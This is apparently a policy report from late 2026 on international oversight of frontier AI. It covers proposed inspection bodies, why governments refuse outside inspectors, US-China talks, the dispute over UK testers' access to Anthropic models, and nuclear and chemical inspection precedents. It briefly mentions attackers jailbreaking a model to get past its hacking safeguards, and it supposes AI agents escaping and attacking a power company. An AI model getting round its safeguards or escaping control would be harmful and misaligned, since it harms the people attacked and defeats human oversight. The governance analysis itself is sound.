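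"Enable verification" could cover anything from comparing written reports to sending inspectors into a data centre. The signatories didn't say what the capability thresholds should be, and crossing one would lead to a meeting of states, with no automatic halt. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* notes that the call is not binding and creates neither an agency nor a compulsory testing regime.

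At its launch, 22 leaders had signed, representing 20 states and the European Commission, with both the president and the prime minister signing for Finland. The other states included Germany, Canada, Australia, Singapore, Kenya, South Africa and Kazakhstan, which has also signed China's WAICO agreement. The United States, China, Britain and France had not signed. None of the six companies in the White House accord is based in a signatory state, so the leaders were mostly asking for oversight of other countries' developers.

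Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, compared the proposed institution to the IAEA, according to Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026). Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, would prefer a similar body within the UN, according to DCNews' *22 de state susțin apelul pentru menținerea inteligenței artificiale „sub control uman”*, a Romanian report based on Politico's. He wanted to keep other options open so that nobody would reject the body merely for being under the UN. Støre hoped the G7 and Britain's G20 presidency would take up the subject, since those groups are more focused. Britain hadn't signed the call, but on 12 November it signed the *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* (Cabinet Office, 2026), agreeing to deepen cooperation with Norway on AI, including international governance.

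### Forbidding some kinds of development

Some researchers think inspectors would arrive too late if states could still build anything they liked. In September 2024, a group of scientists proposed that countries set up cooperating national AI authorities and eventually create an international body to prevent the development of models that could endanger the world, according to Fortune (2024). A year later, more than 200 prominent people, including ten Nobel laureates, called for international "red lines" with robust enforcement by the end of 2026. Transformer's *Nobel laureates and AI developers call for ‘red lines’ on AI* noted that they hadn't specified what the red lines should be. States have not agreed on any red lines, and the deadline is a few weeks away.

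*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) proposes concentrating the most advanced AI work in one secure international facility and prohibiting it everywhere else. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. Member states would share the benefits, and developers could continue with narrower or less powerful systems. A country with a leading AI industry would have to give up its lead and trust the consortium to treat it fairly. The plan would end the race between companies, but the facility would hold enormous power, and there might be no outside competitor or critic able to notice a serious mistake there.

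In November 2025, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published the most detailed draft. MIRI is a nonprofit that believes superhuman AI built with current methods would probably kill everyone. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China. The agreement would ban training runs above 10²⁴ arithmetic operations and monitor those between 10²² and 10²⁴. The ban's threshold is a tenth of the one at which the EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk, so the ban would stop work that many companies now consider routine. People could keep using existing models.

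To enforce the limit, states would have to find their AI chips and move them into monitored facilities. The rule would apply to any group of connected chips more powerful than 16 H100s (an Nvidia chip introduced in 2022). An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second and might achieve 40% of that in training. By a rough calculation, 16 of them would need about five years to reach 10²⁴ operations, which is why the rule could exempt smaller groups. But a hundred such groups working together could do it in 18 days, if slow connections between them didn't waste too much of their capacity, so monitors would have to worry about large numbers of small hidden groups.

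Better algorithms are another way around a limit on computing power. If each year they halved the computing power needed for a given result, after three years a run of 10²⁴ operations would achieve what had previously taken 8 × 10²⁴. The draft therefore bans research that would advance towards superintelligence or make the agreement harder to verify. States would have to police what scientists study and publish. This is much more intrusive than counting chips, and it is harder to do fairly because the same research can make ordinary software cheaper to run.

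The draft allows inspections on suspicion and protects whistleblowers. It also permits members to act against a country that seems to be building superintelligence, even one that never signed, and their measures could extend to sabotage or military force. This threat might deter cheating, but it could also start a war over ambiguous evidence or give a government a pretext to attack a rival's industry.

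Scher and colleagues believe that their agreement would be technically sufficient if states adopted it now, but acknowledge that the political will doesn't exist and that technical advances could weaken it. Whether the burdens it imposes are justified depends mostly on how likely superintelligence is to be catastrophic. Someone who shares MIRI's view of the risk may consider a research ban and foreign inspectors minor burdens by comparison, while someone who puts the risk at one in a thousand could support an incident register and still find this treaty indefensible.

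The table lists the main bodies and proposals as of early December 2026, starting with the four that already exist. None of those four has a right to inspect a developer or a data centre.

| Body | Power | Demand on states | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN scientific panel | Assess published evidence | Accept reports they can't veto | Operating; 40 members |
| UN Global Dialogue | Host discussion | Take part | Next session due in May 2027 |
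| Network of AI institutes | Compare and improve testing methods | Share expertise | Operating; nine countries and the EU |
| WAICO | Promote cooperation and access to AI | Cooperate and consult | Agreement signed in July 2026; at least 34 signatories |
| Manchester Compact | Set common principles and standards | Let independent experts check developers; details undecided | British proposal for November 2027 |
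| Scientists' proposed body | Set containment standards; register incidents | Make companies report and contain models | Open letter of October 2026 |
| Finland and Norway's proposed institution | Set standards, enable verification, convene states | Unclear until states define verification | Call by leaders of 20 states and the European Commission |
| International AI Organization | Certify national regulators | Submit to review; restrict trade with uncertified states | Academic proposal of 2023 |
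| AI counterpart to the IAEA | Inspect sites and systems; restrict deployment in OpenAI's version | Admit foreign inspectors | Proposed since 2023; no draft under negotiation |
| MAGIC | Run the only advanced AI facility | Stop such work everywhere else | Academic proposal of 2023 |
| MIRI's draft agreement | Ban large training runs and some research; inspect | Surrender control of most AI chips to monitoring | Draft of 2025; no state has adopted it |

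## Why governments refuse outside inspection

Outside the EU, no government has publicly agreed to let foreign or international inspectors examine the AI developers on its territory. Governments have several separate reasons for this, though officials who explain it tend to mention sovereignty or national security. A measure that addresses one reason may not address another. For example, rules that keep inspectors away from military files won't reassure a government that thinks its rival controls the inspectors.

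### Law, secrets and industrial advantage

A state normally decides who may search buildings on its territory, and a treaty that lets inspectors search them also binds later governments. In the United States, a treaty needs the consent of two-thirds of the Senate. The Constitution also protects companies from unreasonable searches, so inspectors might need a warrant if a developer refused to let them in. China's 2021 Data Security Law forbids anyone in the country to give data stored there to foreign courts or law-enforcement bodies without official approval. A government that wanted inspections could change its law or negotiate inspection terms that comply with it, so a government that cites only its law may well have another reason for refusing.

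Military and intelligence secrets make inspection harder to negotiate. Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) says that Anthropic's engineers reportedly help the National Security Agency use the company's Mythos model in cyber operations against adversaries. An inspector who studied those operations might learn which systems the agency attacks and how. China would have similar worries. In *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, published by the US-government-funded VOA, Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, says that the Chinese army has tried to use AI to make decisions faster than its adversaries.

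Negotiators can exempt military work from an agreement, as the EU's AI Act does, but each side may then suspect the other of moving forbidden projects onto a military base.

Governments also want to protect their companies' commercial lead. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent argued in November that the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models is for American laboratories to stay ahead, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. Inspectors could leak the leader's methods, and any limits they enforced would probably restrict the leader most. A country that is behind therefore has an incentive to support inspection, so the leader may dismiss its offer of mutual inspection as self-serving even if it is sincere.

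### Cheating and domestic politics

A government may refuse inspection because it expects inspectors to miss its rival's violations, even if it trusts them to treat its own companies fairly. Suppose inspectors can find nearly every large data centre in a country with a free press, public planning records and listed companies, but only half of those in a more secretive country. The open country would have to keep to the limits while the other could secretly exceed them. This is a good argument only against weak inspection, but stronger inspection would expose more secrets.

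Leaders also have to think about their supporters. VOA quotes President Trump as opposing "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" AI. A leader who has said that would be embarrassed to let in international inspectors on any terms.

Governments also face lobbying from companies. On 2 June 2026 Trump signed an executive order asking developers to submit models voluntarily for 30 days of safety testing before release. Chatham House says lobbying reportedly cut the period from 90 days. Companies that objected to 90 days of voluntary testing by their own government would probably object more to compulsory inspection by foreigners.

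American politics could also shift toward accepting outside inspection. In November, Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, published an essay about the risk of losing control of AI. Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of Congress, then called for an urgent pause in advanced AI development. If Congress came to agree with her, it might accept inspections in the United States in order to get them in China.

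In China, foreign inspectors who read training records could learn how companies apply the government's censorship rules. The government might not want them to publish that information, even if it had no military value.

### Who would control the inspectors

In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the Trump administration complained that Chinese companies had tried to shape international standards for facial recognition and surveillance, and promised to counter Chinese influence in international standards bodies. Chinese commentators are just as suspicious of American motives. Asia Times (2026) reports that several of them, along with state media, said Washington wanted AI talks because it feared that Beijing was gaining an advantage. They also expected Washington to tighten its controls on Chinese AI.

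Governments have fought over control of even the UN's scientific panel on AI, which can't demand documents. Tony Oweke represented 134 developing countries in the UN negotiations on AI. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, he writes that his bloc wanted governments to have a limited role in guiding the panel and more say in nominating its experts. Richer countries "fervently opposed" any channel for government influence. Both sides agreed more easily that technology companies should not influence the panel, although four of its 40 experts work mainly for big American technology firms.

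An inspectorate would cause the same dispute with more at stake. Governments would have to agree on who hires the inspectors, who may order a visit, and who reads the report before anyone acts on it.

### States without frontier developers

Countries with no frontier developer have much less to lose from inspections. Their hospitals, banks and ministries may use foreign models whose faults they can't examine, and an accident with one of those models could harm them as much as it harms the country that built it. They therefore have good reason to want oversight of other countries' companies and a seat on the body that conducts it. Most of the states that support Finland and Norway's call for an international institution have no frontier developer.

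Governments also worry about being excluded from advanced AI. At their summit in June 2026, the G7 countries discussed a scheme to give "trusted partners" access to the most advanced AI. Chatham House expects these discussions to increase other countries' fears of a widening gap in capability and cybersecurity. A government that is behind might support an international body mainly because membership would bring access or technical help.

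A state can easily call for inspections that would take place in other countries. Its support is more convincing if it also accepts inspections at home. Norway may face that choice, since Chatham House lists it and the United Arab Emirates as places where the United States is investing in AI data centres. An inspectorate that counted chips would need to enter these data centres, and the American companies using them might object.

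### How much an inspection must reveal

Rivals may refuse inspection even when both would gain from an agreement. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020), Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman explain that inspectors must see enough to catch cheating, but what they see may also help a rival compete with the inspected state or attack it. In some cases, any inspection thorough enough to catch cheating would reveal too much. Coe and Vaynman found evidence of this problem in three arms races that account for almost 40% of the world's arming over the past two centuries.

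Suppose two countries agree to limit their largest training runs. A country that cheats gains 10 if nobody finds out and loses 40 if inspectors catch it. If they catch it with probability *p*, its expected gain from cheating is

10(1 − *p*) − 40*p* = 10 − 50*p*.

Cheating stops paying when *p* reaches 10/50, or 0.2. The inspectors therefore need at least a one-in-five chance of catching a violation.

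A country that intends to keep the agreement gains 6 from it, perhaps because it can spend less on racing its rival. But inspectors learn some of its secrets, and they learn more if they look harder to raise *p*. If the harm from this exposure is 20*p*, the country accepts inspection only if 20*p* is at most 6, so *p* can't exceed 0.3. An agreement is possible with any *p* between 0.2 and 0.3. At 0.25, for example, the honest country comes out ahead by 1, while a country that cheated would expect to lose 2.5 by doing so.

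If the penalty for cheating falls from 40 to 20, *p* must reach 10/30, about 0.33. An honest country would then lose nearly 6.7 through exposure for an agreement worth only 6, so it refuses, even though neither country has become more hostile or dishonest. The table shows some other changes.

| Change from the first example | Lowest *p* that deters cheating | Highest *p* an honest state accepts | Is a deal possible? |
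|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.20 | 0.30 | Yes |
| Penalty falls to 20 | 0.33 | 0.30 | No |
| Successful cheating gains 20 | 0.33 | 0.30 | No |
| Exposure costs 40*p* | 0.20 | 0.15 | No |
| Penalty falls to 20, but exposure costs only 10*p* | 0.33 | 0.60 | Yes |

If the United States and China made an AI agreement, other countries would struggle to punish either one for cheating, though they could impose heavy sanctions on a small state that cheated. The main penalty might be that the other side also abandons the agreement, which a country with a secret lead may not mind much.

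The gain from cheating may also be unusually large. If a government believes that the first country to build a much more capable AI will dominate the others, it will expect its rival to take great risks to be first, and will demand intrusive inspections. A government that expects slow progress can accept a higher chance of missing a violation.

The example assumes that both countries have the same amount to lose, but one reluctant country is enough to prevent a deal. It also assumes that exposure rises steadily with detection, when inspectors might learn a great deal from one badly chosen file without getting any closer to catching a cheat. Better inspection methods could break this link, as in the last row. Satellites and spies also give each side some chance of catching the other without inspectors, so an agreement has less to add.

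### Technology with both civilian and military uses

Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe (2023) ask in *Dual Use Deception* why states manage to control some technologies and not others. Nearly every technology has both civilian and military uses, so that alone can't explain the difference. They consider two features:

- How easily an outsider can tell military uses from civilian ones. If they look alike, inspectors need more intrusive access to detect a violation.
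- How far the technology is integrated into the rest of the economy and the armed forces. The more widely a state uses it, the more unrelated secrets inspectors will come across.

Vaynman and Volpe argue that states have the most trouble agreeing to limit a technology when its military uses are hard to distinguish from its civilian ones and it is widely integrated into both the military and the civilian economy. They compared modern armament technologies and found that the pattern of agreements strongly supported this theory.

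AI seems hard to inspect without exposing secrets, because the same model can have both harmless and harmful uses. A model that finds flaws in software could help a bank fix its own systems or help a spy break into a foreign ministry's. An inspector who saw only the model's weights couldn't tell which use its owner intended. To find out, she might need logs of what the model did, and those could include hospital records, company secrets and military plans. Inspectors therefore have to look harder for the same chance of detecting a violation, and governments risk exposing more secrets by letting them.

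A treaty could avoid the first problem by limiting all large training runs, whatever their purpose. Inspectors would then measure computing power instead of judging intentions. But countries would also give up civilian benefits, so the agreement would be worth less to them. A narrower agreement would preserve more of those benefits but be harder to check.

### The American position

The Trump administration objects mainly to outsiders controlling American AI. On 24 September 2025 Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told the UN Security Council that the United States totally rejected efforts by international bodies to "assert centralized control and global governance of AI". Trump had supported international verification a day earlier, but of biological weapons, not of AI. He proposed to enforce the ban on those weapons with "an AI verification system that everyone can trust".

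The United States has objected even to a UN panel that only summarises evidence and can't inspect anyone. The General Assembly created the panel without a vote, but when it appointed the members in February 2026, the United States asked for a vote and lost by 117 to 2. Only Paraguay sided with it, while Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. The American delegate called the panel an overreach of the UN's mandate. The United States can't have been protecting secrets from such a panel, so it was objecting to the UN having this role at all.

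Chatham House says the administration prefers bilateral partnerships, which often include AI developers. In these, the administration can choose its partner, set the terms and leave when it likes, none of which a multilateral inspectorate would allow.

### The Chinese position

China's official texts are much more favourable to international governance. Its Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023 supports discussing an international AI institution within the UN. It also calls for respect for national sovereignty and opposes exclusive groups that obstruct other countries' development. China voted for the members of the UN panel and has since founded its own organisation, WAICO.

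Xi Jinping repeated this message at his meetings with Trump in 2026. *‘Under human control’* (Business Times, 2026) reported that Xi urged safeguards at the White House in September, while Trump resisted curbs. In November, Xi told Trump that their countries should "ensure that AI remains under human control", according to the state news agency Xinhua, cited in *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (Rediff, 2026).

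China has endorsed international oversight and agreed to some cooperation, but it hasn't committed to admitting inspectors or granted them access. Its 2023 initiative mentions testing and risk assessment but not foreign access to Chinese laboratories. The American refusal may make this position easier to maintain, since China doesn't have to say how it would receive inspectors while the United States won't discuss inspections.

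It is also hard to tell how much China's support depends on being behind the United States. Bessent says China is probably many years behind in chips. If so, limits on the most advanced AI would restrain American companies first, though a government that is behind can still sincerely worry about accidents.

### What the two governments agreed in 2026

Neither the US nor the Chinese government has agreed, in September or since, to let the other or a third party inspect any AI laboratory, data centre or company's records.

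The September summit produced a channel for reporting incidents and a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) noted that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would tell the other. *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (CBS News, 2026) found no major breakthrough, though analysts valued the working groups as a way to stop disputes from escalating.

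A communication channel between Washington and Beijing could be useful in an emergency. If an American company's AI agents escaped and attacked a Chinese power company, Washington could use the channel to explain that it hadn't ordered the attack, but Beijing would have no right to check that claim against the agents' logs.

On 10 November Bessent described plans for the next round of talks between the US and China. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he expected the two countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. This would help each country test its own models, but neither would learn what the other's models had done. Six days later, the US Commerce Department further restricted Chinese access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese customers rent in overseas data centres.

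Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump told NBC afterwards that they both wanted at least minimal guardrails for AI. When asked what these would be, he said they hadn't gone into definitions, according to a Romanian report, *Trump a dezvăluit ce a discutat cu Xi Jinping între patru ochi*. In its account of the meeting, China promised more cooperation on AI, but The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* again reported no major breakthrough.

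Bessent gave the most specific account, telling CNBC the leaders had agreed that neither country should launch a major military operation without a human involved. VOA notes that no written statement from the talks included this. The two countries had put more in writing in November 2024, when Xi and President Biden each announced that humans should keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons.

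The Shenzhen understanding would be very hard to check. An inspector would need to see how each army's command systems work, which is among the last things either army would reveal. Even with that access, an officer who approved every machine recommendation within two seconds would count as human involvement. Liao worries that commanders under pressure could come to rely on machines this way unless governments define which decisions must stay with people.

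### The order of June 2026

The American government has been willing to control access to AI models itself. On 12 June 2026, it barred all foreign nationals from Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic says the order came in a letter that arrived at 5:21 p.m. and gave no details of the government's security concern. A member of the House of Lords said the company had less than 90 minutes to comply.

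The government apparently worried that attackers could "jailbreak" Fable by getting around the safeguards that stop it from helping with hacking. The Next Web's *Britain lobbied Trump for an exemption from the Anthropic AI ban* reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had told officials about one such method. Anthropic replied that the method had revealed only minor, previously known flaws, which other public models could also find. It said it supported the government's power to block unsafe models, but through a transparent legal process based on technical facts.

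A close alliance and an early look at the models didn't guarantee Britain continued access. A minister told the Lords that AISI had been among a handful of organisations with access to both models before release, according to Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Prime Minister Keir Starmer's government spent the following weekend lobbying for an exemption, but a source close to Trump told The Telegraph that there was "zero chance" of one. Anthropic had also offered the EU access to Mythos in early June, after weeks of negotiations, but the order ended that access within days.

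On 26 June the government relaxed the order, letting Anthropic supply Mythos 5 to more than 100 selected American companies and federal agencies. On 30 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick lifted the licence requirement for both models, according to Cyber Security News (2026), and Fable returned worldwide on 1 July.

When access returned, Anthropic promised to give federal authorities its frontier models to test before release and to assign research teams to government priorities (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). The order therefore left the American government with more access to Anthropic's models than before, while foreign testers still depended on the company's invitation.

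### The dispute over Britain's testers

AISI's next difficulty was Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic released on 1 September. The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* says, citing the Financial Times, that it was the first major model withheld from AISI before launch, and that comparable American organisations did get access. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* reports that AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, told a parliamentary committee that no organisation outside the United States had the model. The EU's cybersecurity agency began testing the older Mythos 5 in September, after its own long negotiations.

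A possible explanation emerged on 24 September, when Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) until an American review. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) says the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director and that a British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg. A senior American official said the aim was to secure American systems before sharing the models with partners, and that this was the policy for every new frontier model, "because they're American companies".

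Politico said Anthropic appeared to have complied with the White House's request so far, and Anthropic had said it was coordinating with the government to expand access to Mythos 5.1. But Anthropic never publicly said why it had withheld the model from AISI. It may have been following the request, or it may have limited access on its own initiative because it expected one.

AISI got early access to OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which was released at about the same time as Mythos 5.1, so the policy looks less consistent than the official suggested. American testers may already have finished with Astra, or the White House may not have pressed OpenAI as hard. Neither company commented on Politico's report.

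Some of the American case is reasonable. If a model can find serious flaws in government software, officials will want to fix them before more people learn about them. A short, fixed delay for British testers would give officials time to do that, but an indefinite delay would waste a lot of expertise, because Britain's AISI has more capacity overall than its American counterpart, according to AVERI's Miles Brundage.

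Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute, a British policy organisation, suspected a deeper motive, arguing that Washington increasingly treats its AI lead as a security asset. AISI, a British institute that depends on early access to American models, could then look like an attempt to govern American technology from abroad. He called it "unserious" for Britain to rely on AISI in its AI strategy for more than the next two years.

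Washington dropped the request within weeks, according to a Telegraph report of 11 October cited in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). The next day the British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that Britain had kept its access. He credited a recent summit with King Charles for bringing ministers and technology executives together, according to a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV Profit. The conversations there made him "very confident" that AISI could test the latest models, but he didn't claim that they had produced a permanent guarantee.

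Coe and Vaynman's argument explains American caution towards China better than it explains this dispute. Britain is an ally, its testers had handled secret models for years, and nobody publicly accused them of leaking. The more likely motives seem to be industrial advantage, a wish to decide who sees American technology, and the official's concern about securing American systems first.

### The state as gatekeeper

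In June the American government used a legal order, but in September a request seems to have been enough. A developer has good reason to comply with such requests if it sells to federal agencies, needs official goodwill before it lists its shares, or fears another export order. Bove mentions the first two reasons in Anthropic's case, and after June the company also knew how quickly the government could make it switch off a model.

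Export experts told Reuters that the June order had a weak legal basis, because foreign customers use these models remotely and nothing physically leaves the country. But a company that challenges such an order in court may lose months of sales even if it wins, so the order can work without a court ever ruling on its legality.

Ed Newton-Rex, who campaigns on AI and creators' rights, said that an institute relying on developers to volunteer their models "has no teeth", and he wants governments to make testing compulsory. This would solve only part of Britain's problem, because the US government could still forbid a developer to share a model with foreigners, just as it could forbid sharing a model that the European Commission had demanded to see. The developer could then obey both the US and British governments only by not selling the model in Britain, so British hospitals and companies would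 lose access to it and AISI still wouldn't have tested it.

A paper from the University of Surrey advises mid-sized countries to negotiate guaranteed access through agreements between governments rather than commercial contracts. This is sensible, because the American government would then have to break its own promise if it cut off British testers. It could still cut them off in an emergency, so a useful agreement would specify who can declare one, how long a suspension may last and how the testers regain access.

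A government's control over access to its developers can also help inspectors. If the government joined an inspection treaty, it could order its developers to cooperate, and inspectors wouldn't need a separate invitation from each company. The United States is home to most of the leading developers, so its consent could give inspectors access to more laboratories than years of negotiation with companies. For the same reason, its refusal is difficult to work around, except where a developer has already published its model's weights.

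## What made states accept inspectors in other fields

Most governments that would refuse foreign inspection of AI developers already accept it in other fields. Inspectors from international bodies visit nuclear plants in Japan, chemical factories in China and the offices of aviation regulators almost everywhere. Governments agreed to each kind of inspection for different reasons. In two cases, they negotiated over inspections but failed to reach agreement, on atomic energy in 1946 and on biological weapons in 2001.

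### The Baruch Plan

In June 1946 the United States, then the only country with atomic bombs, proposed an International Atomic Development Authority to the United Nations. The financier Bernard Baruch presented the plan, under which the authority would own or manage all dangerous atomic work and inspect the rest. No permanent member of the Security Council could veto the punishment of a country that cheated. The United States would give up its bombs once the controls were working.

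Five days later the Soviet Union proposed the opposite order, banning atomic bombs and destroying existing ones before setting up any system of control. Each government had reason to object to the other's plan. The American plan required Moscow to open its territory and give up its own programme while Washington kept its bombs for an unspecified time. Under the Soviet plan, Washington would have to disarm before it could check that nobody else was building a bomb. A UN commission approved the American plan in December by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the Security Council never adopted it. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949.

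The two sides disagreed mostly about who should take the first risk. An AI agreement could fail the same way if the country in the lead wanted to accept limits only after its rival had admitted inspectors.

### Safeguards in civilian nuclear plants

The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 required much less of countries that already had nuclear weapons. The others promised not to acquire them and to let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check all their nuclear material. In return, they got access to civilian nuclear technology and a promise that the nuclear-armed states would negotiate towards disarmament. Many of the countries that joined gave up little because they had no plans to build a bomb. Suppliers also increasingly refused to sell reactors and fuel to countries without inspections.

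Under the standard IAEA agreement, a state declares its nuclear material, and inspectors compare each plant's accounts with their own measurements. They can use seals and cameras to keep watch between visits. Inspectors on routine visits can go only to agreed points in declared plants. In 2024 the IAEA carried out more than 3,000 inspections and other field activities at over 1,300 facilities and other locations.

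West German and Japanese companies also feared that nuclear inspectors would learn their commercial secrets while American and British competitors escaped inspection. In December 1967 President Lyndon Johnson offered to open American nuclear sites to the International Atomic Energy Agency, except those with direct significance for national security, and Britain made a similar offer. Although both countries already had nuclear weapons, they offered to accept inspections to show foreign companies that their competitors would bear some of the same burden.

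The standard agreement also requires inspectors to concentrate on material that could readily be made into a weapon and to do as little as possible elsewhere, according to the IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025).

### Wider access after Iraq

Iraq had a safeguards agreement, and inspectors regularly visited its main nuclear research centre. After the 1991 Gulf War, new inspection teams with much broader powers from the Security Council found a secret weapons programme. Part of it was at the same centre, in buildings the regular inspectors had never entered. Those inspectors had been checking what Iraq declared and had no good way to look for anything else.

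In 1997, the agency's board approved a remedy, the Model Additional Protocol. A state that adopts it must also report on uranium mines, fuel research and the manufacture of certain equipment. Inspectors can go to more places, usually with 24 hours' notice, and can ask to see any building on a nuclear site with as little as two hours' notice if they are already there. They can take dust samples, which may contain traces of undeclared uranium. According to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Additional Protocol* (2021), the protocol is meant to let the agency give assurance about undeclared activities as well as declared ones.

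Each state chooses whether to accept the IAEA's Additional Protocol. At the end of June 2025, 191 states had safeguards agreements in force with the agency, and 144 of them also had the protocol in force. Guinea and Somalia brought it into force in 2026, according to the European Union's *EU Statement on Agenda item 5(c)* (2026), which raised the total to 146. Almost three decades after the agency's board approved the protocol, more than 40 states with safeguards agreements still hadn't brought it into force.

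Brazil, the best-known objector, argues that a voluntary step shouldn't become the standard by which the agency judges every state, according to Hiroshima for Peace. South Africa, which built nuclear weapons and then dismantled them, wants every state to join. Suppliers can add some pressure by making the protocol a condition of supply. Hiroshima Prefecture (2026) includes this condition among the export controls it reviews when assessing countries' nuclear policies. Australia, for example, requires the protocol of countries without nuclear weapons that want to buy its uranium.

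### Lighter terms for nuclear-armed states

Of the 144 protocols, those of India and the five nuclear-armed states that the treaty recognises have much lighter terms. The United States, Russia, China, Britain and France offer the agency a list of civilian sites, and it inspects only some of them. The American protocol lets the government exclude anything it considers important to national security. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the treaty and accept inspections only at particular sites.

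When the strongest states have accepted intrusive inspections of their weapons, it has been from each other. Under a 1987 treaty that banned a class of missiles, American inspectors watched the gates of a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk, and Soviet inspectors watched one in Utah. Each side could stop cooperating if the other did, and each had something similar to lose. A later treaty, New START, let the United States and Russia each inspect the other up to 18 times a year. They paused the inspections in 2020 because of the pandemic. Russia refused to resume them after it invaded Ukraine, so even a balanced arrangement lasted only while both governments wanted it.

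### Where nuclear inspection broke down

North Korea expelled its inspectors in December 2002, announced a month later that it was leaving the treaty, and tested a bomb in 2006. Inspectors had found discrepancies in its accounts a decade earlier but couldn't make the government explain them.

Iran has stayed in the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty but has kept inspectors away from the sites that Israel and the United States bombed in June 2025. Before the attacks, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) calculated that Iran had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, not far below the 90% needed for a bomb, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*. Nobody outside Iran can now say with confidence where that uranium is. Murphy's *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites* (2026) reports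 that the only inspections in the latest quarter were at the undamaged Bushehr power station.

The IAEA's board referred Iran to the UN Security Council in September 2026, but Russia or China could veto any penalty there. Iran argues that attacks on its facilities made ordinary safeguards legally untenable (IAEA, 2026). In *On the NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran*, Iran's ambassador, Najafi (2026), also accused the United States of breaking a memorandum weeks after it was signed. Western governments reply that the agency sees no technical obstacle to a visit and that Iran can't suspend its obligations. They have the better legal case, but other governments will have noticed that inspectors used to visit the enrichment plants that were bombed. A state that expects an attack may worry that inspectors' reports will help the attacker choose targets.

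### Inspecting private chemical plants

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, applies the same rules to every member. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) has verified the destruction of all the stockpiles that eight members declared. It also inspects private companies, which makes it a closer precedent for AI than most arms-control bodies.

OPCW inspectors made 200 visits to industrial sites in 2024 (OPCW, 2025). Of these, 137 were to ordinary chemical plants, which are inspected because somebody might adapt them to make weapons. Each of these 137 visits took about eight inspector-days, equivalent to four people for two days. China, which has the world's largest chemical industry, had received 500 industrial inspections by November 2024, more than 10% of the world total (OPCW, 2024). So the Chinese government lets international inspectors into commercial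 sites when other countries accept the same visits.

A routine inspection mainly checks that a plant's declaration is accurate. The American Chemical Society describes these visits as cooperative. For the least sensitive plants, companies get at least five days' notice and the visit normally lasts no more than a day. If an American company refuses, the government can ask a judge for a warrant. This deals with a constitutional problem that inspectors of AI developers would also face.

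Chemical manufacturers helped write the rules of the Chemical Weapons Convention. Companies and governments met in Canberra in 1989 to discuss the treaty, and several countries ran practice inspections at working plants before the negotiations ended. Industry representatives advised on which chemicals to list, how much paperwork to require and how to protect confidential information. The companies didn't sell nerve gas and didn't want the public to associate them with it. They also stood to lose trade if their own countries didn't join, because the treaty restricts sales of some chemicals to countries that stay out. In 1997, as the US Senate debated ratification, the American manufacturers' association estimated that staying out could cost its members up to $600 million a year in exports. The Senate approved the treaty by 74 votes to 26.

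A country's chemical industry is also one of the factors that determine whether it sits on the Executive Council that runs the OPCW, according to NTI's *Organization for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons*.

OPCW inspections depend on members paying their dues. Members had agreed to raise the number of industrial inspections to 241 in 2027, according to the UK government's *Statement to the 30th session of the conference of states parties*. But about a quarter of the 2026 budget was still unpaid in November, and the head of the OPCW asked every division to pause operations from 1 December, according to TASS's *OPCW to partially suspend operations starting December 1* (2026). A government can therefore weaken inspections by paying late, even if it never refuses one.

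### How managed access works

A member that suspects another of cheating can request a challenge inspection of any site, declared or not. The host can't simply refuse. Under Article IX of the Chemical Weapons Convention, it must provide access for the sole purpose of settling the suspicion, but it may protect sensitive matters that have nothing to do with chemical weapons. The treaty's annex sets out how to do both:

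1. The accusing state names the site and explains its suspicion. The Executive Council has 12 hours to stop the inspection, which requires three-quarters of its members.
2. The host gets at least 12 hours' notice before the team arrives in the country. It can propose a different boundary around the site, but inspectors may monitor vehicles leaving while the two sides negotiate.
3. The host must give the team access inside the boundary within 108 hours of its arrival in the country.
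4. The host negotiates what inspectors will see there. It can remove sensitive papers, cover equipment and log off computers. It can also restrict chemical tests to whether a listed chemical is present, or ask the inspectors to pick a sample of rooms.
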